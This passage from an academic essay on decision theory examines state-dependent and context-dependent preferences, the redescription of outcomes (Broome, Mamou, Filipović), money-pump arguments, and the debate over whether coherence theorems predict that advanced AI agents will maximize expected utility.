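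We need more information than Ben's choices among acts to separate the two. In *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983) dropped state-independence and instead required the agent's actual preferences to be consistent with those it would have under a hypothetical probability distribution over states. We might ask Ben which delivery he would choose if he were equally likely to be in either place. With the first combination of utilities, he would still choose the office, for an expected utility of 2 against 1. With the second, he would choose home, for 2.5 against 1.25. But this works only if he reasons with the probabilities we stipulate. *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) points out that the 1983 system depends on an arbitrary choice of auxiliary probability and so doesn't guarantee a unique result. The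 2000 paper further develops a system, first designed by Karni and Schmeidler, that does guarantee one.

Tsakas's own solution uses a second uncertainty, about something the agent has no stake in once the state is known. Suppose the husband is in a drug trial and has an even chance of getting the drug or a placebo. His wife thinks the drug would raise his chance of recovery from 10% to 30%. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which treatment he got, so her bets about the treatment reveal her beliefs. They show that she would think a placebo 25% likely if he recovered and 56.25% likely if he didn't. These must average to the 50% she was told, which is possible only if she gives him a 20% chance of recovery overall. The probability that he both recovers and got the placebo is then 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. Dividing by 0.5, the probability of the placebo, gives the 10% chance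 of recovery she originally assigned him without the drug.

The problem is harder when we don't know what an agent believes about how the world works. Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI Safety* that the same behaviour fits many combinations of world-model and goal, so we can't infer both from behaviour without further assumptions. An AI system that acts differently in two contexts might therefore want different things in them or have different beliefs about them.

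### Bolker and Jeffrey: ranking propositions

In Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, for which Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem, the agent ranks propositions. States, acts and outcomes are all propositions, so we can join a context to an outcome with the word "and". For example, "Ben drinks tea and he is at the office" can be more desirable than "Ben drinks tea and he is at home". The theory needs no state-independence axiom. It also considers only acts that the agent believes it can perform, so Ben doesn't have to rank an act that results in his drinking tea at the office while he is at home.

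If X and Y can't both be true, the desirability V of "X or Y" is the average of their desirabilities, weighted by probability:

V(X or Y) = [P(X)V(X) + P(Y)V(Y)] / P(X or Y)

For example, "Ben drinks tea tomorrow" is true if he drinks tea at the office or at home. If the two places are equally likely given that he drinks tea, the proposition's desirability is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5, the same as the expected utility we found earlier.

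Besides completeness, transitivity and continuity, Bolker's theorem has two main axioms. Averaging requires that "X or Y" rank between X and Y. Impartiality concerns two equally desirable propositions X and Y. Suppose that Z is incompatible with both and either better or worse than both, and that "X or Z" is exactly as good as "Y or Z". Then X and Y must be equally probable, and the axiom requires "X or W" to be exactly as good as "Y or W" for every other proposition W incompatible with both. If a ranking of a sufficiently rich set of propositions satisfies these axioms, some probability function P and desirability function V represent it.

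These functions are even less determinate than Savage's. Suppose Ben would rather be at home than at the office tomorrow, and his ranking fits a probability of 0.5 for each place, with a desirability of 1 for home and −1 for the office. If everything he ranks has a desirability above −5/3 on this scale, the ranking also fits a probability of 0.8 and a desirability of 0.625 for home, and a probability of 0.2 and a desirability of −2.5 for the office. So joining the context to the outcome doesn't by itself solve the identification problem. Bradley notes that adding direct comparisons of probability, or including conditional propositions in the ranking, can give a more determinate result.

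Jeffrey's way of evaluating acts is also disputed, because it uses the probability of a context given the act, even if the act doesn't cause the context. In Bradley's example, eating at an expensive restaurant is good evidence of being rich, so the theory can recommend it to someone who can't afford it. Causal decision theory avoids this by using the probability that a state would hold if the agent performed the act.

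Neither version helps unite Ann's rankings. The propositions R and H already describe her Saturday in full, and she has one desirability function for them at work and another at home.

### Whether there are coherence theorems

People in AI safety have used theorems as well as money pumps to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. Elliott Thornley's 2023 paper *There are no coherence theorems* reconstructs their argument. The argument's first premise is that, according to certain theorems, an agent that can't be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if some available alternative is better in a respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The second premise is that sufficiently advanced artificial agents won't pursue dominated strategies. The conclusion is that these agents will be representable as maximizing expected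 utility.

Thornley answers that no theorem supports the first premise. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem implies that an agent who doesn't maximize expected utility violates at least one of the four axioms, but it implies nothing about what the agent loses. The same is true of Savage's theorem and the Bolker-Jeffrey theorem. Dutch book arguments do concern guaranteed losses from sets of bets, but they restrict only an agent's degrees of belief. The closest candidate is the Complete Class Theorem, by which a policy for acting on observations is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some probability distribution. But this theorem assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

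Money-pump arguments could settle what the theorems leave open only if the argument for completeness works. Thornley argues that it doesn't, because an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid the loss by taking account of the options it has already turned down.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected that the theorems are plainly relevant to coherence, whatever we call them. He compared denying that there are coherence theorems to denying that there are impossibility theorems about voting because the assumptions of Arrow's theorem don't always hold. He also doubted that the writers the essay criticizes believed every advanced AI would maximize expected utility. Thornley replied that the essay disputes the weaker claim that any agent who doesn't maximize expected utility would pursue a dominated strategy in at least one situation. Habryka's complaint about the essay's title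 seems fair, but it doesn't show that this weaker claim is true.

Others proposed restricting the premise to agents with complete and transitive preferences, for which the Complete Class Theorem does support it. Thornley accepts the restricted claim but points out that completeness and transitivity are a large part of what the argument was supposed to establish.

Charlie Steiner, another commenter, argued that an agent that avoids losses by sticking to its past choices will look from the outside as if its preferences were complete. Another added that decision theory is only about such outward behaviour. Thornley's answer applies directly to context-dependent preferences. Suppose an agent pays to trade vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. If it cares only about flavours, it has pursued a dominated strategy. If it cares about the sequence of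 trades, it may have got what it wanted. So we can't predict whether the agent will change its behaviour until we specify what its preferences are about.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) agrees that the coherence arguments are weaker than AI alignment researchers have often presumed. It adds that, for a large class of utility functions, computing the choices that satisfy the axioms is intractable, so an agent with limited resources may do better by maximizing only approximately. Levine, however, still calls von Neumann and Morgenstern's result a "coherence theorem", and suggests that competition may favour agents that are well described as maximizing something, because agents with intransitive preferences pay for trades that return them to where they started. This is a reason to expect coherence in some environments, but it is an empirical hypothesis about selection, not part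 of the theorem.

One critic of the essay proved a small theorem about exploitation. Let A(v, w) be the amount an agent would pay to move from world v to world w, and suppose that no series of moves back to the starting point costs the agent money overall. Then if the agent would pay to move from the first world to the second, and from the second to the third, it must demand payment to move from the third back to the first, because otherwise the three moves together would cost it money. Thornley accepted the proof but noted that it rules out only cycles, which is much less than showing that the agent maximizes expected utility. The critic acknowledged that the definition of A requires an agent that can compare every pair of worlds and whose valuations don't change over time. Ann has one such function at work and another at home, so the theorem applies to each separately but not to a series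 of trades made partly in one place and partly in the other.

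## Counting the context as part of the outcome

The representation theorems don't specify how much detail to put into an outcome. In Ben's case, we can replace "tea" with two outcomes, "tea at the office" and "tea at home", and split "coffee" in the same way. Philosophers call this reindividuation, and a plainer word is redescription.

Decision theorists routinely redescribe outcomes. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, imagines a flatmate who sees her drink coffee one morning and tea the next, although both were available each day. If he describes the outcomes only as "coffee" and "tea", her choices look inconsistent unless she is indifferent between them. He knows she isn't, because she would have made the same choices even if he had misplaced the drink she wanted. The inconsistency disappears once he adds that she had an important meeting on the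 second day and wanted to stay calm. Economists have to do the same for a shopper's choice between apples and oranges, which changes with the season and with what else the shopper buys.

### Building one utility function out of several

Suppose we know only what Ben drinks once he is in a place. We can give his preferred drink in each place a utility of 1 and the other drink 0, so that u_office(tea) = 1 and u_home(coffee) = 1. To combine these two functions into one, we need two more numbers for each context c:

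U(x, c) = a_c u_c(x) + b_c, where a_c > 0

Here b_c is the value to Ben of having the worse drink in context c, and a_c is how much he gains by having the better one instead. His original utilities (tea 4 and coffee 2 at the office, coffee 5 and tea 1 at home) give a_office = 2, b_office = 2, a_home = 4 and b_home = 1.

Ben's choices within a context don't determine either number, because the zero and the unit of each scale are arbitrary. The table compares Ben with two other men who also drink tea at the office and coffee at home. All three have the same utilities at home.

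| | a_office, b_office | Tea, coffee at the office | Drink he orders if either place is equally likely | Where he would rather be, with his preferred drink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 2, 2 | 4, 2 | coffee (3.5 against 2.5) | home (5 against 4) |
| Man who cares more about his office drink | 6, −2 | 4, −2 | tea (2.5 against 1.5) | home (5 against 4) |
| Man who likes the office more | 2, 5 | 7, 5 | coffee (5 against 4) | office (7 against 5) |

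We can learn about a_c from an order Ben places in advance. If p is the probability that he will be at the office, the expected utility of ordering tea exceeds that of ordering coffee by p × a_office − (1 − p) × a_home. He therefore orders tea only if p is above two thirds. If we know p, we can work out the ratio of a_home to a_office from the point at which he switches. But we can't learn anything about b_c from his order, because he gets b_c whichever drink he orders.

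The value of b_c matters only when Ben can influence where he will be, and then it gives him a reason to seek some contexts and avoid others. We can't remove this reason by adjusting b_office, because no value makes him indifferent between home and the office whatever drinks are available. Setting b_office to 3, for example, makes tea at the office exactly as good as coffee at home. But if both places ran out of tea, he would stay at home, where coffee is worth 5, because coffee at the office is worth only 3.

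*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) gives a general version of this result, taken from a textbook by the economist David Kreps. The agent ranks policies, which specify what to do in each state, while the probabilities of the states stay fixed. If we know those probabilities, the ranking determines the agent's utilities except for a common scale and a separate constant for each state, which plays the role of b_c. If we don't know them, we also can't separate a state's weight from its probability, as with Ben's cake. To find the constants, we also need comparisons between states, such as an official's choice of which of two cities gets a programme when the budget covers only one.

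Some people may be unable to make these comparisons. *What Will Be Best for Me?* (Baumann, 2018) argues that when a big decision changes a person's own standards for a good life, the options may not be comparable. The person might then have no reason to choose one over the other. If so, there would be no correct a_c and b_c to discover, and any U(x, c) we wrote down would include comparisons the person doesn't make.

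### When the context is what else was on offer

A context can also be a menu, the set of options from which someone chooses. Mamou retells an example from the economist Amartya Sen in which a friend offers a guest two desserts and will eat whichever one the guest leaves. Given an orange and a big apple, the guest takes the big apple. Given an orange and a small apple, he takes the orange. But given the two apples, he politely takes the small one. If we describe the outcomes only by the fruit he eats, he prefers the big apple to the orange, the orange to the small apple, and the small apple to the big one.

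The guest could happily eat the big apple if his friend put it on his plate, but he dislikes taking it and leaving her the smaller one. We can therefore split "the big apple" into a polite outcome and a rude one. He ranks the polite big apple first, then the orange, then the small apple, then the rude big apple, so his preferences no longer form a cycle.

The guest chooses a piece of fruit, which can appear on several menus, but his preferences concern complete outcomes, which include whether he was rude. Suppose he takes a big apple from a bowl with two big apples and a small one, but takes the small one if his friend first removes the other big apple. His choices of fruit violate a standard condition, named after Sen, that an option chosen from a larger menu should also be chosen from any smaller menu that still contains it. His preferences between outcomes haven't changed, but taking the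 remaining big apple would now be rude, so it would lead to a different outcome.

We therefore need a rule for which outcome each option leads to on each menu. If the outcome is always just the fruit, the rule makes polite guests look irrational. If every fruit on every menu leads to a different outcome, no two choices from different menus can conflict. For this guest, the outcome needs to include only his fruit and whether he left his friend the worse of two apples.

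The philosopher John Broome's character Maurice also chooses in a circle. He would rather stay at home than visit Rome, and visit Rome than go mountaineering, but he chooses mountaineering over staying at home. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović 2024) gives Maurice's reasons. Cities bore him and mountains frighten him. He also thinks it is cowardly to stay at home when he could go mountaineering, but cultured to choose Rome over mountaineering. If we count staying at home with cowardice and staying at home without it as different outcomes, he ranks home without cowardice first, then Rome, then mountaineering, then home with cowardice.

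This description has to be true of Maurice. The philosopher James Dreier, whom Mamou quotes, suggests asking Maurice whether he prefers the mountains to home because he cares about how that choice relates to the alternative. If he simply hadn't noticed that his preferences formed a circle, Dreier thinks they are irrational after all. The cross-context question also tests whether the description is true. While Maurice is choosing between home and Rome, we can ask what he would want if the choice were between home and mountaineering. He would want to go mountaineering, because he already dislikes the thought of being a coward, so his answers agree across menus, as Ben's do across places.

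The Upfront Money Pump shows why this matters. Suppose Maurice plans to stay at home. A seller offers to leave him alone for a small payment. If Maurice refuses, the seller will offer him Rome and then, if he refuses that too, mountaineering. If he refused all three offers, he would be at home as a coward, his worst outcome. He would therefore accept mountaineering if he had already refused Rome, and he would accept Rome to avoid mountaineering.

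If he thinks it cowardly to pay someone not to offer him a climb, he keeps his money at the start and goes to Rome. If he doesn't, he pays and stays at home without shame. He couldn't have had that for free, because refusing every offer would have left him ashamed. Either way, the seller hasn't made him pay for something he could have kept for nothing.

### Preferences between impossible options

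Maurice's new ranking puts "staying at home when the alternative was Rome" above mountaineering. Nobody can offer him a choice between these two, because once mountaineering is an option, staying at home means turning it down. But von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires him to rank them, along with every lottery between them. Ben doesn't have this problem, because he can choose between tea at the office and coffee at home by deciding where to spend the morning.

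If a preference is a disposition to choose, it is hard to see what Maurice's preference between these outcomes could be. If it is a judgement, he can have it without ever acting on it. Suppose a friend will toss a coin to decide Maurice's weekend. If it lands heads, he can choose between home and Rome, and if it lands tails, he must go mountaineering. He can hope for heads because he would like to stay at home without shame, even though he can't control the toss.

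Thoma nevertheless thinks that the preferences in decision theory are best understood as summaries of what people choose or would choose. Her flatmate says she chose tea because she wanted to stay calm. A decision-theoretic model instead assigns her a preference between two very detailed outcomes, which might specify the quality of the tea and whether she is using the last bag. Someone who chooses without much thought may never form such a preference, which is a good reason not to assume that every detailed ranking exists in someone's mind. But Maurice could easily tell us whether he would rather have a quiet weekend at home or a frightening one in the mountains, and a summary of his possible choices would leave out that answer.

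Dreier proposed using this impossible comparison as a test. Maurice's circle of choices is rational if he prefers staying home, when the alternative was Rome, to mountaineering. Mamou objects with two more characters who make the same choices. Mauricette loves skiing and loves Rome, but she is homesick in Rome if she knows she could have stayed at home. Her reasons seem as good as Maurice's, but nothing suggests that she has the preference Dreier's test requires. Alanis is like Mauricette except that she does have this preference, because she enjoys the relief of not being homesick. She passes the test, but the preference it checks for doesn't explain her choices.

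These cases show that Dreier's test can lead us to ask about the wrong outcome. For Mauricette and Alanis, we need to split visiting Rome into visiting it instead of going mountaineering and visiting it instead of staying at home. We could ask each of them whether that difference matters to her. Mamou considers a broader version of the test that covers all such comparisons, and objects that it demands too much of the agent and doesn't explain why the preferences arise. The first objection is weaker if we ask only about the difference the agent gives as a reason.

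Koch and colleagues build impossible options into their theory from the start. They study people who care about what would have happened if they had chosen differently. For instance, a doctor may think a patient's death is worse if she gave an experimental drug when the standard treatment would have saved the patient than if she gave the standard treatment when the drug would have. A utility function that covers only the chosen treatment and its result can't represent this view. Koch and colleagues therefore include in each outcome what would happen to the patient under every available treatment.

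Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies to these larger outcomes too, so a ranking that satisfies the four axioms maximizes the expected value of what Koch and colleagues call a *counterfactual utility*. The ranking has to cover policies that no doctor could carry out, such as giving the drug only to patients who would survive with it and die without it. Doctors can't identify these patients, because they see each patient's result under only one treatment. If we add an axiom that the results of rejected options don't matter, the theory reduces to ordinary expected utility.

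Other statisticians had objected that counterfactual utilities can produce cycles. Koch and colleagues show how this happens with three independent lotteries, each of which pays one of three amounts with equal probability:

- A pays 2, 4 or 9.
- B pays 1, 6 or 8.
- C pays 3, 5 or 7.

Suppose someone cares only about getting more than the rejected lottery would have paid. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with a probability of 5/9, so this person chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. But if the outcomes include what the other lottery would have paid, "A instead of B" and "A instead of C" are different prospects. The person's ranking of these prospects is transitive, because "A instead of B", "B instead of C" and "C instead of A" tie at the top and the three reverse choices tie at the bottom.

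The same approach can make choices that seem to violate independence consistent with it. In an experiment that Koch and colleagues take from Kahneman and Tversky, most people preferred $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000. Most also preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first pair with a 75% chance of nothing mixed into each option, so independence requires anyone who prefers the $3,000 option in the first pair to prefer it in the second. If we count only money, the usual choices violate the axiom. Koch and colleagues show that a utility function that includes regret at missing a larger prize fits both choices and satisfies independence when the regret counts as part of the outcome.

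They also describe a way to prevent cycles among the lotteries themselves, which is to fix a list of lotteries in advance and let the value of each depend on the whole list, even when only some of them are available. The resulting choices are always transitive. But replacing one lottery on the list can reverse someone's preference between two others, even if the replaced lottery was never available. A person whose preferences over the larger outcomes are coherent can therefore still have preferences between ordinary lotteries that depend on context.

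### When the context is only a description

In the cases so far, something about the world differs between contexts, even if it is only what would have happened otherwise. In *Against extensionality*, Bermúdez (2022) defends preferences that change with how a person describes the same outcome. He calls these descriptions frames. In Aeschylus's play *Agamemnon*, the king's fleet can't sail to Troy unless he sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis. According to Bermúdez, Agamemnon prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people, and prefers failing them to murdering his daughter, even though he knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act.

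Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical and argues that they can be rational. People can't evaluate an outcome without describing it, he says, so they rank outcomes under descriptions. Agamemnon then ranks three things, with no cycle among them. The reasons people notice also depend on the description. When Macbeth thinks of killing King Duncan as bravely taking the throne, he can hardly see his duties as Duncan's host and subject. A rational person facing a complicated decision should be sensitive to all the relevant reasons, and may therefore need to consider the decision under several descriptions. Bermúdez concludes that the resulting preferences are as rational as the process that produced them.

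He distinguishes these cases from most framing experiments, in which participants don't realize that two descriptions are equivalent and change their answers when someone tells them. In reply, Mandel (2022) argues in *Framing, equivalence, and rational inference* that the descriptions are sometimes not equivalent. Levy (2022) argues in *Framing provides reasons* that a description can be implicit testimony, so a participant who responds to it is responding to evidence. If either is right about an experiment, its participants resemble Bradley's traveller, who changed plans after hearing about roadworks on the radio.

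Agamemnon doesn't learn anything when he switches descriptions. *Defining preferences over framed outcomes does not secure agents' rationality* (2022) objects that we can't restrict the preferences of the agents in Bermúdez's examples to outcomes under descriptions, because they know that both descriptions apply to one outcome. Comparing Agamemnon with Maurice supports this objection. Maurice can stay at home with or without being a coward, depending on what else he could have done, but Agamemnon can't follow Artemis's will without killing Iphigenia. If we split her death into two outcomes, we give one event two names, and he still has to decide whether to kill her.

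Several critics think Agamemnon has one ranking and faces a painful trade-off. Lau, in *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational framing effects, and the extensionality principle*, reads his two preferences as holding only when all else is equal. Someone who prefers coffee to tea in this sense can still choose tea over an overpriced, watery coffee. Weisel and Zultan (2022) similarly argue that Bermúdez confuses preferences between outcomes with preferences between aspects of outcomes. On this view, Agamemnon values both his daughter's life and obedience to Artemis, and his preference about the sacrifice depends on how he weighs them.

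Lau gives the same kind of answer to Bermúdez's account of self-control. Bermúdez imagines someone who prefers a small reward now to a larger one later, but prefers having successfully resisted temptation to the small reward. The person can therefore resist by thinking of getting the larger reward as having successfully resisted temptation. Lau replies that if resisting temptation is valuable, its value was always part of the outcome and the person had failed to count it. This is the kind of redescription that works for Ben, because a person who waits really does resist temptation.

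In a passage quoted in *Can quasi-cyclical preferences be rational?* (Dohrn, 2024), Bermúdez answers his critics by arguing that some reasons lose their force when a person steps back from the description that made them vivid, so it may be impossible to combine them into one overall preference. Dohrn replies that this doesn't show that preferences depend on descriptions. It may show only that some reasons don't influence preferences that are independent of descriptions. He also asks why we should attribute both preferences to Macbeth, given that he kills Duncan. Bermúdez points to Macbeth's remorse, but Dohrn thinks that a later change of preference, or a wish that Macbeth always had and overrode, would explain the remorse equally well.

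If Agamemnon has no overall preference, we can understand him in two other ways. Sher and McKenzie, in *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects*, point out that requiring the same preference under every description presupposes complete preferences. If two ways of evaluating the sacrifice leave him without a settled ranking, he has no single preference that could change with the description. Alternatively, his ranking might change as he moves between them. Dohrn reports that Pettigrew suggests reading the behaviour in such cases this way. We could ask Agamemnon, while he thinks of himself as a father, what he wants to do when he next thinks of himself as a commander. If as a father he wants to spare Iphigenia even when he next thinks as a commander, and as a commander he wants to sacrifice her even when he next thinks as a father, his preferences shift in the same way as Ann's.

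### Why redescription works for Ben but not for Ann

We could try to treat Ann's free Saturday like Ben's drinks, by replacing "the hike" with "the hike, as judged at work" and "the hike, as judged at home". But these aren't two different Saturdays. She would walk the same path in the same weather, and both judgements would be about that walk. To get outcomes that really differ, we have to add something that can vary, such as where she makes the final decision. Let R_w and H_w be the report and the hike when she decides at work, and R_h and H_h the same two when she decides at home. A single utility function can then fit what she chooses in each place:

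U(R_w) > U(H_w)
U(H_h) > U(R_h)

However, R and H already included everything about the Saturday that Ann cares about, and she doesn't care where she makes the decision. So at work she finds R_w exactly as good as R_h, and H_w exactly as good as H_h, and she ranks both versions of the report above both versions of the hike. At home she reverses that order. Her two rankings still disagree as much as before, but about four outcomes instead of two.

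The function U can't represent this indifference. If U(R_w) = U(R_h) and U(H_w) = U(H_h), the two inequalities above contradict each other. So U fits Ann's choices only if its values depend partly on where she decides, and Ann doesn't care about that in either place.

Another woman might really have the utility function U. Suppose she thinks that decisions she makes at home should put her private life first, and cares about this for its own sake. Whether she was at her desk or at home, she would say that she wants to spend Saturday on the report if she decides at work, and on the hike if she decides at home. Her preferences are situated, like Ben's, and she has no reason to bind herself before she leaves the office. Ann does have a reason, because at work she wants to finish the report wherever she makes the final decision. A trader who dealt with Ann in both places could exploit the difference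 between what she wants at work and what she wants at home.

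## Whether redescription makes coherence empty

The function U fits every choice Ann makes on the spot, but it doesn't describe what she cares about. If we may add any detail to an outcome, we can find such a function for anyone. The emptiness problem is that no pattern of choice would then violate the axioms of expected utility theory, so we would learn nothing about an agent from hearing that its preferences are coherent.

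Filipović illustrates it with an investor called Herb, who is choosing between shares in Fiat, Renault and Volkswagen and whose only aim is a high return. Herb hates the idea of buying Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen, but likes it when the alternative is Renault. He picks Fiat over Renault, Renault over Volkswagen, and Volkswagen over Fiat. Let F_R be Fiat when the alternative is Renault, and F_V Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen. Herb's ranking is then

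F_R ≻ R ≻ V ≻ F_V

and the cycle has gone. The same trick works on any cycle, because we can always divide one of the options according to what else was available. Maurice, who thought it cowardly to stay at home when he could go mountaineering, had a reason for dividing his outcomes, but the trick doesn't need one.

### Broome's argument against Humeans

John Broome raised the problem in the book *Weighing Goods* (1991) and returned to it in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993). He argues against a view of practical reason, going back to David Hume, that no preference is irrational by itself. Hume held that someone could prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger without being irrational. A moderate Humean adds that a person's preferences must be consistent with each other, and many philosophers understand the axioms of decision theory as requirements of this kind. An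 extreme Humean accepts any set of preferences.

Mamou reconstructs Broome's argument in seven steps, which come to this:

1. Rational preferences are transitive.
2. Maurice seems rational, although he chooses home over Rome, Rome over mountaineering, and mountaineering over home.
3. We can reconcile these claims by dividing "staying at home" into two outcomes.
4. But if we may divide outcomes however we like, we can do the same for every cycle, and transitivity forbids nothing.
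5. To prevent this, we must either refuse to count some outcomes as different, or count them as different and require people to be indifferent between them.
6. A moderate Humean can't accept either restriction, because both imply that some preferences are irrational by themselves.
7. So the moderate Humean has to become an extreme one or, in Broome's words, "cease to be a Humean".

Broome's conclusion is about what he calls practical preferences, which are preferences between options that someone could choose between. By transitivity, Herb's new ranking commits him to preferring F_R to both V and F_V. But nobody can offer him either choice, so nothing he buys could show that he lacks these preferences.

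Broome isn't a Humean and accepts the restrictions in step 5. He proposes that we distinguish two outcomes if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He calls such a difference a justifier, and it is one because it changes how good the outcome is. Maurice has a justifier if staying at home really is cowardly when he could have gone mountaineering.

This rule is hard to apply without already knowing the answer. Filipović imagines that Maurice would spend his weekend at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. To decide whether that makes the weekend worse in a way that counts, we must first decide whether Maurice may rationally care about feeling silly, which is what we wanted the rule to settle. If the feeling counts, Herb can ask why his hatred of buying Fiat doesn't, since both are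 unpleasant feelings that come from the alternatives. If it doesn't count, Maurice can ask why he should ignore something that matters to him.

### Replies that start from what the agent cares about

James Dreier, in *Rational preference* (1996), hopes to show that decision theory can be a large part of a Humean account of practical rationality. He replies to Broome by asking Maurice whether he cares how his choice relates to the alternative. The question is more useful for Herb. As Filipović describes him, Herb wants only a high return, and Fiat shares pay the same whichever shares he turned down, so F_R and F_V are equally good by his own standard. Treating them as different options would misdescribe him, so he really does have cyclic preferences.

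Suppose a colleague of Herb's makes the same choices but cares about the pairings for their own sake, and would accept a lower return to avoid a bad one. His taste is odd, but his preferences don't conflict, and a Humean has no reason to call them irrational.

Filipović objects that Dreier's approach is too weak. If we credit Herb with the preferences that his new ranking requires, such as preferring F_R to V, he passes Dreier's test while still choosing in a circle. This is a good objection to the test, which we already had reason to doubt because of Mamou's characters Mauricette and Alanis. It is less persuasive against the question of what Herb cares about, because someone who wants only a high return can't consistently prefer F_R to F_V.

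The philosopher Philip Pettit gave a more general account in 1991. Mamou explains it with John, who wants to see a film tonight, although going would disappoint his mother. One property of the evening attracts John and another puts him off. Pettit holds that properties like these, not whole prospects, move people to choose, so we should distinguish outcomes by the properties that people desire. Decision theory can't identify these properties by itself, so Pettit thinks it has to rely on our everyday understanding of each other's minds. Mamou finds this last step unsupported.

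"Being next to Volkswagen on a list" is a property too, so Pettit's rule doesn't exclude Herb's colleague. But it does let us check an explanation, because a property can turn up in many outcomes. If Maurice dislikes being a coward, this should also affect whether he complains to his landlord or admits a mistake at work. If cowardice matters only in the one comparison where he needs it to break a cycle, we have reason to doubt his explanation.

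In reply, Mamou denies step 6, arguing that decision theory already assumes a complete description of what matters to the agent. In a textbook problem about bets on the colour of a ball, we are supposed to care only about the money. If we also enjoyed looking at red balls, the description of the bets would be incomplete. Maurice can describe his options with the cowardice or without it, but he can't say that both descriptions are complete. If the one without it is complete, his preferences are intransitive and therefore irrational, but if the one with it is complete, they are fine. Decision theory doesn't determine which description is complete, so a moderate Humean can accept the theory without taking a position on which divisions are legitimate.

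The same reasoning applies to an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman in which a disease is expected to kill 600 people. Most participants prefer a programme that saves 200 people for certain to one with a one-third chance of saving everyone. But they also prefer a one-third chance that nobody dies to a programme under which 400 people die for certain. These are the same two programmes in different words. Mamou points out that we can call the participants inconsistent only if we assume that they care only about how many people live or die.

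Mamou wants a separate theory of representation to determine which descriptions are acceptable before decision theory is applied. Filipović replies that the completeness assumption doesn't exclude anything by itself, because Herb could insist that the pairings are relevant to him. If the separate theory ruled out his claim, that theory, not the assumption, would solve the problem. Mamou concedes that Humeans might still lose the argument at this earlier stage.

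I think the Humean can nevertheless keep something from Mamou's reply.

What someone cares about is a fact about them, and they can misreport it or fail to notice it, so Herb can't make his preferences consistent just by saying that the pairings matter to him. Broome is right that Herb's choices alone could never show that his preferences are inconsistent, but they can show it when combined with the fact that he wants only a high return.

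Mamou concludes that Jeffrey's theory needs an account of relevance too, even though it gives the same recommendations however finely we divide a proposition. Suppose Maurice assigns a desirability of 4 to staying at home without cowardice, 3 to Rome, 2 to mountaineering and 1 to staying at home as a coward. If he thinks that staying at home is as likely as not to be cowardly, its desirability is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5, between Rome and mountaineering. If he learns that the alternative is Rome, the probability of cowardice falls to 0 and home is worth 4. If he learns that it is mountaineering, the probability rises to 1 and home is worth 1. His choices form a circle because his beliefs change, while the four desirabilities he started with stay the same. Mamou's reason for the conclusion is that we could calculate this only because we already knew that Maurice cared about cowardice.

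### Why money pumps need a standard for outcomes

Filipović (2023) argues in *The Problem of Reindividuation and Money-Pump Arguments* that money pumps can't show which descriptions are legitimate, and that Mamou's solution makes this problem worse. If outcomes include whatever the agent finds relevant, the victim of a pump can always reply that what he ended up with isn't a worse version of what he started with. Humeans must then either accept Broome's conclusion or stop using money pumps to justify the axioms.

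In Filipović's example, Maurice starts with a mountaineering trip. He pays a little to swap it for Rome, and a little more to stay at home instead. When the seller then offers him mountaineering again, staying at home would be cowardly, so he pays a third time and is back where he started. Broome thinks this is unfair to Maurice, because the third offer turns a weekend without shame into a shameful one. It is as though the seller "stole his shirt and then sold it back to him". Filipović answers that the seller doesn't know anything that Maurice doesn't, and that if the axioms have any practical value, they should protect people from trades like these.

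Maurice can avoid this pump through foresight, as Mr. S could avoid the simplest one. If Maurice knows about all three offers, he can see that swapping Rome for home would lead him to pay for mountaineering, so he stops at Rome. He has paid once, for something he prefers to what he had. Filipović's broader point still holds, though. Sellers trade in things like train tickets. A pump shows irrationality only if the ticket someone ends up with counts as the same outcome as the one they could have kept, minus some money, and the pump alone can't establish that.

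Mr. S could use this gap to escape the Upfront Money Pump. He prefers A−, the full professorship minus $20, to the associate professorship B. But he might prefer B to "A− when I could have kept A". He would then refuse to pay the dean, accept B at the next offer and lose no money, even though he still prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

*Money-Pump Arguments* rules out this redescription with the Principle of Individuation by Rational Indifference, which treats two final outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between getting one for certain and getting the other for certain. Gustafsson holds that rationality requires indifference between A− and "A− when I could have kept A", so they count as one outcome and Mr. S has to pay.

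The principle also extends money pumps to some preferences that nobody could act on. Suppose someone prefers mountaineering to "staying at home when the only alternative is Rome", prefers that to Rome, and prefers Rome to mountaineering. This is a cycle, but no seller can offer the first comparison. Gustafsson argues that a person may rationally care about being a coward but not about the alternative as such. We should therefore treat the weekend at home as staying at home without being a coward. Someone could choose between that and mountaineering, for instance if a doctor had told them not to climb, so a pump becomes possible.

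One worry about the principle is that it seems to make sameness intransitive. Nobody can taste the difference between coffee with one lump of sugar and coffee with two, or between two lumps and three, but people can tell one from three. If rationality requires indifference between cups that we can't tell apart, the principle seems to make one lump the same as two, and two the same as three, but not one the same as three. Gustafsson replies that we can tell the first two cups apart indirectly, because only the cup with one lump tastes different from the cup with three.

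A more serious problem is that the principle relies on a substantive standard, a view about what a rational agent may care about. Money pumps were attractive partly because they seemed to need only the agent's own preferences. Koch and colleagues allowed people to regret missing a larger prize, and treated this regret as part of the outcome. If such regret is rational, we need to explain why it is irrational for Mr. S to mind paying for what he could have had for free, as many people do. Without an explanation, a Humean can reject the indifference that Gustafsson requires, and the pump no longer shows that Mr. S is irrational. Anyone who uses the pump to predict how AI systems will behave must also show that those systems would follow the same standard.

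### Letting the requirements vary

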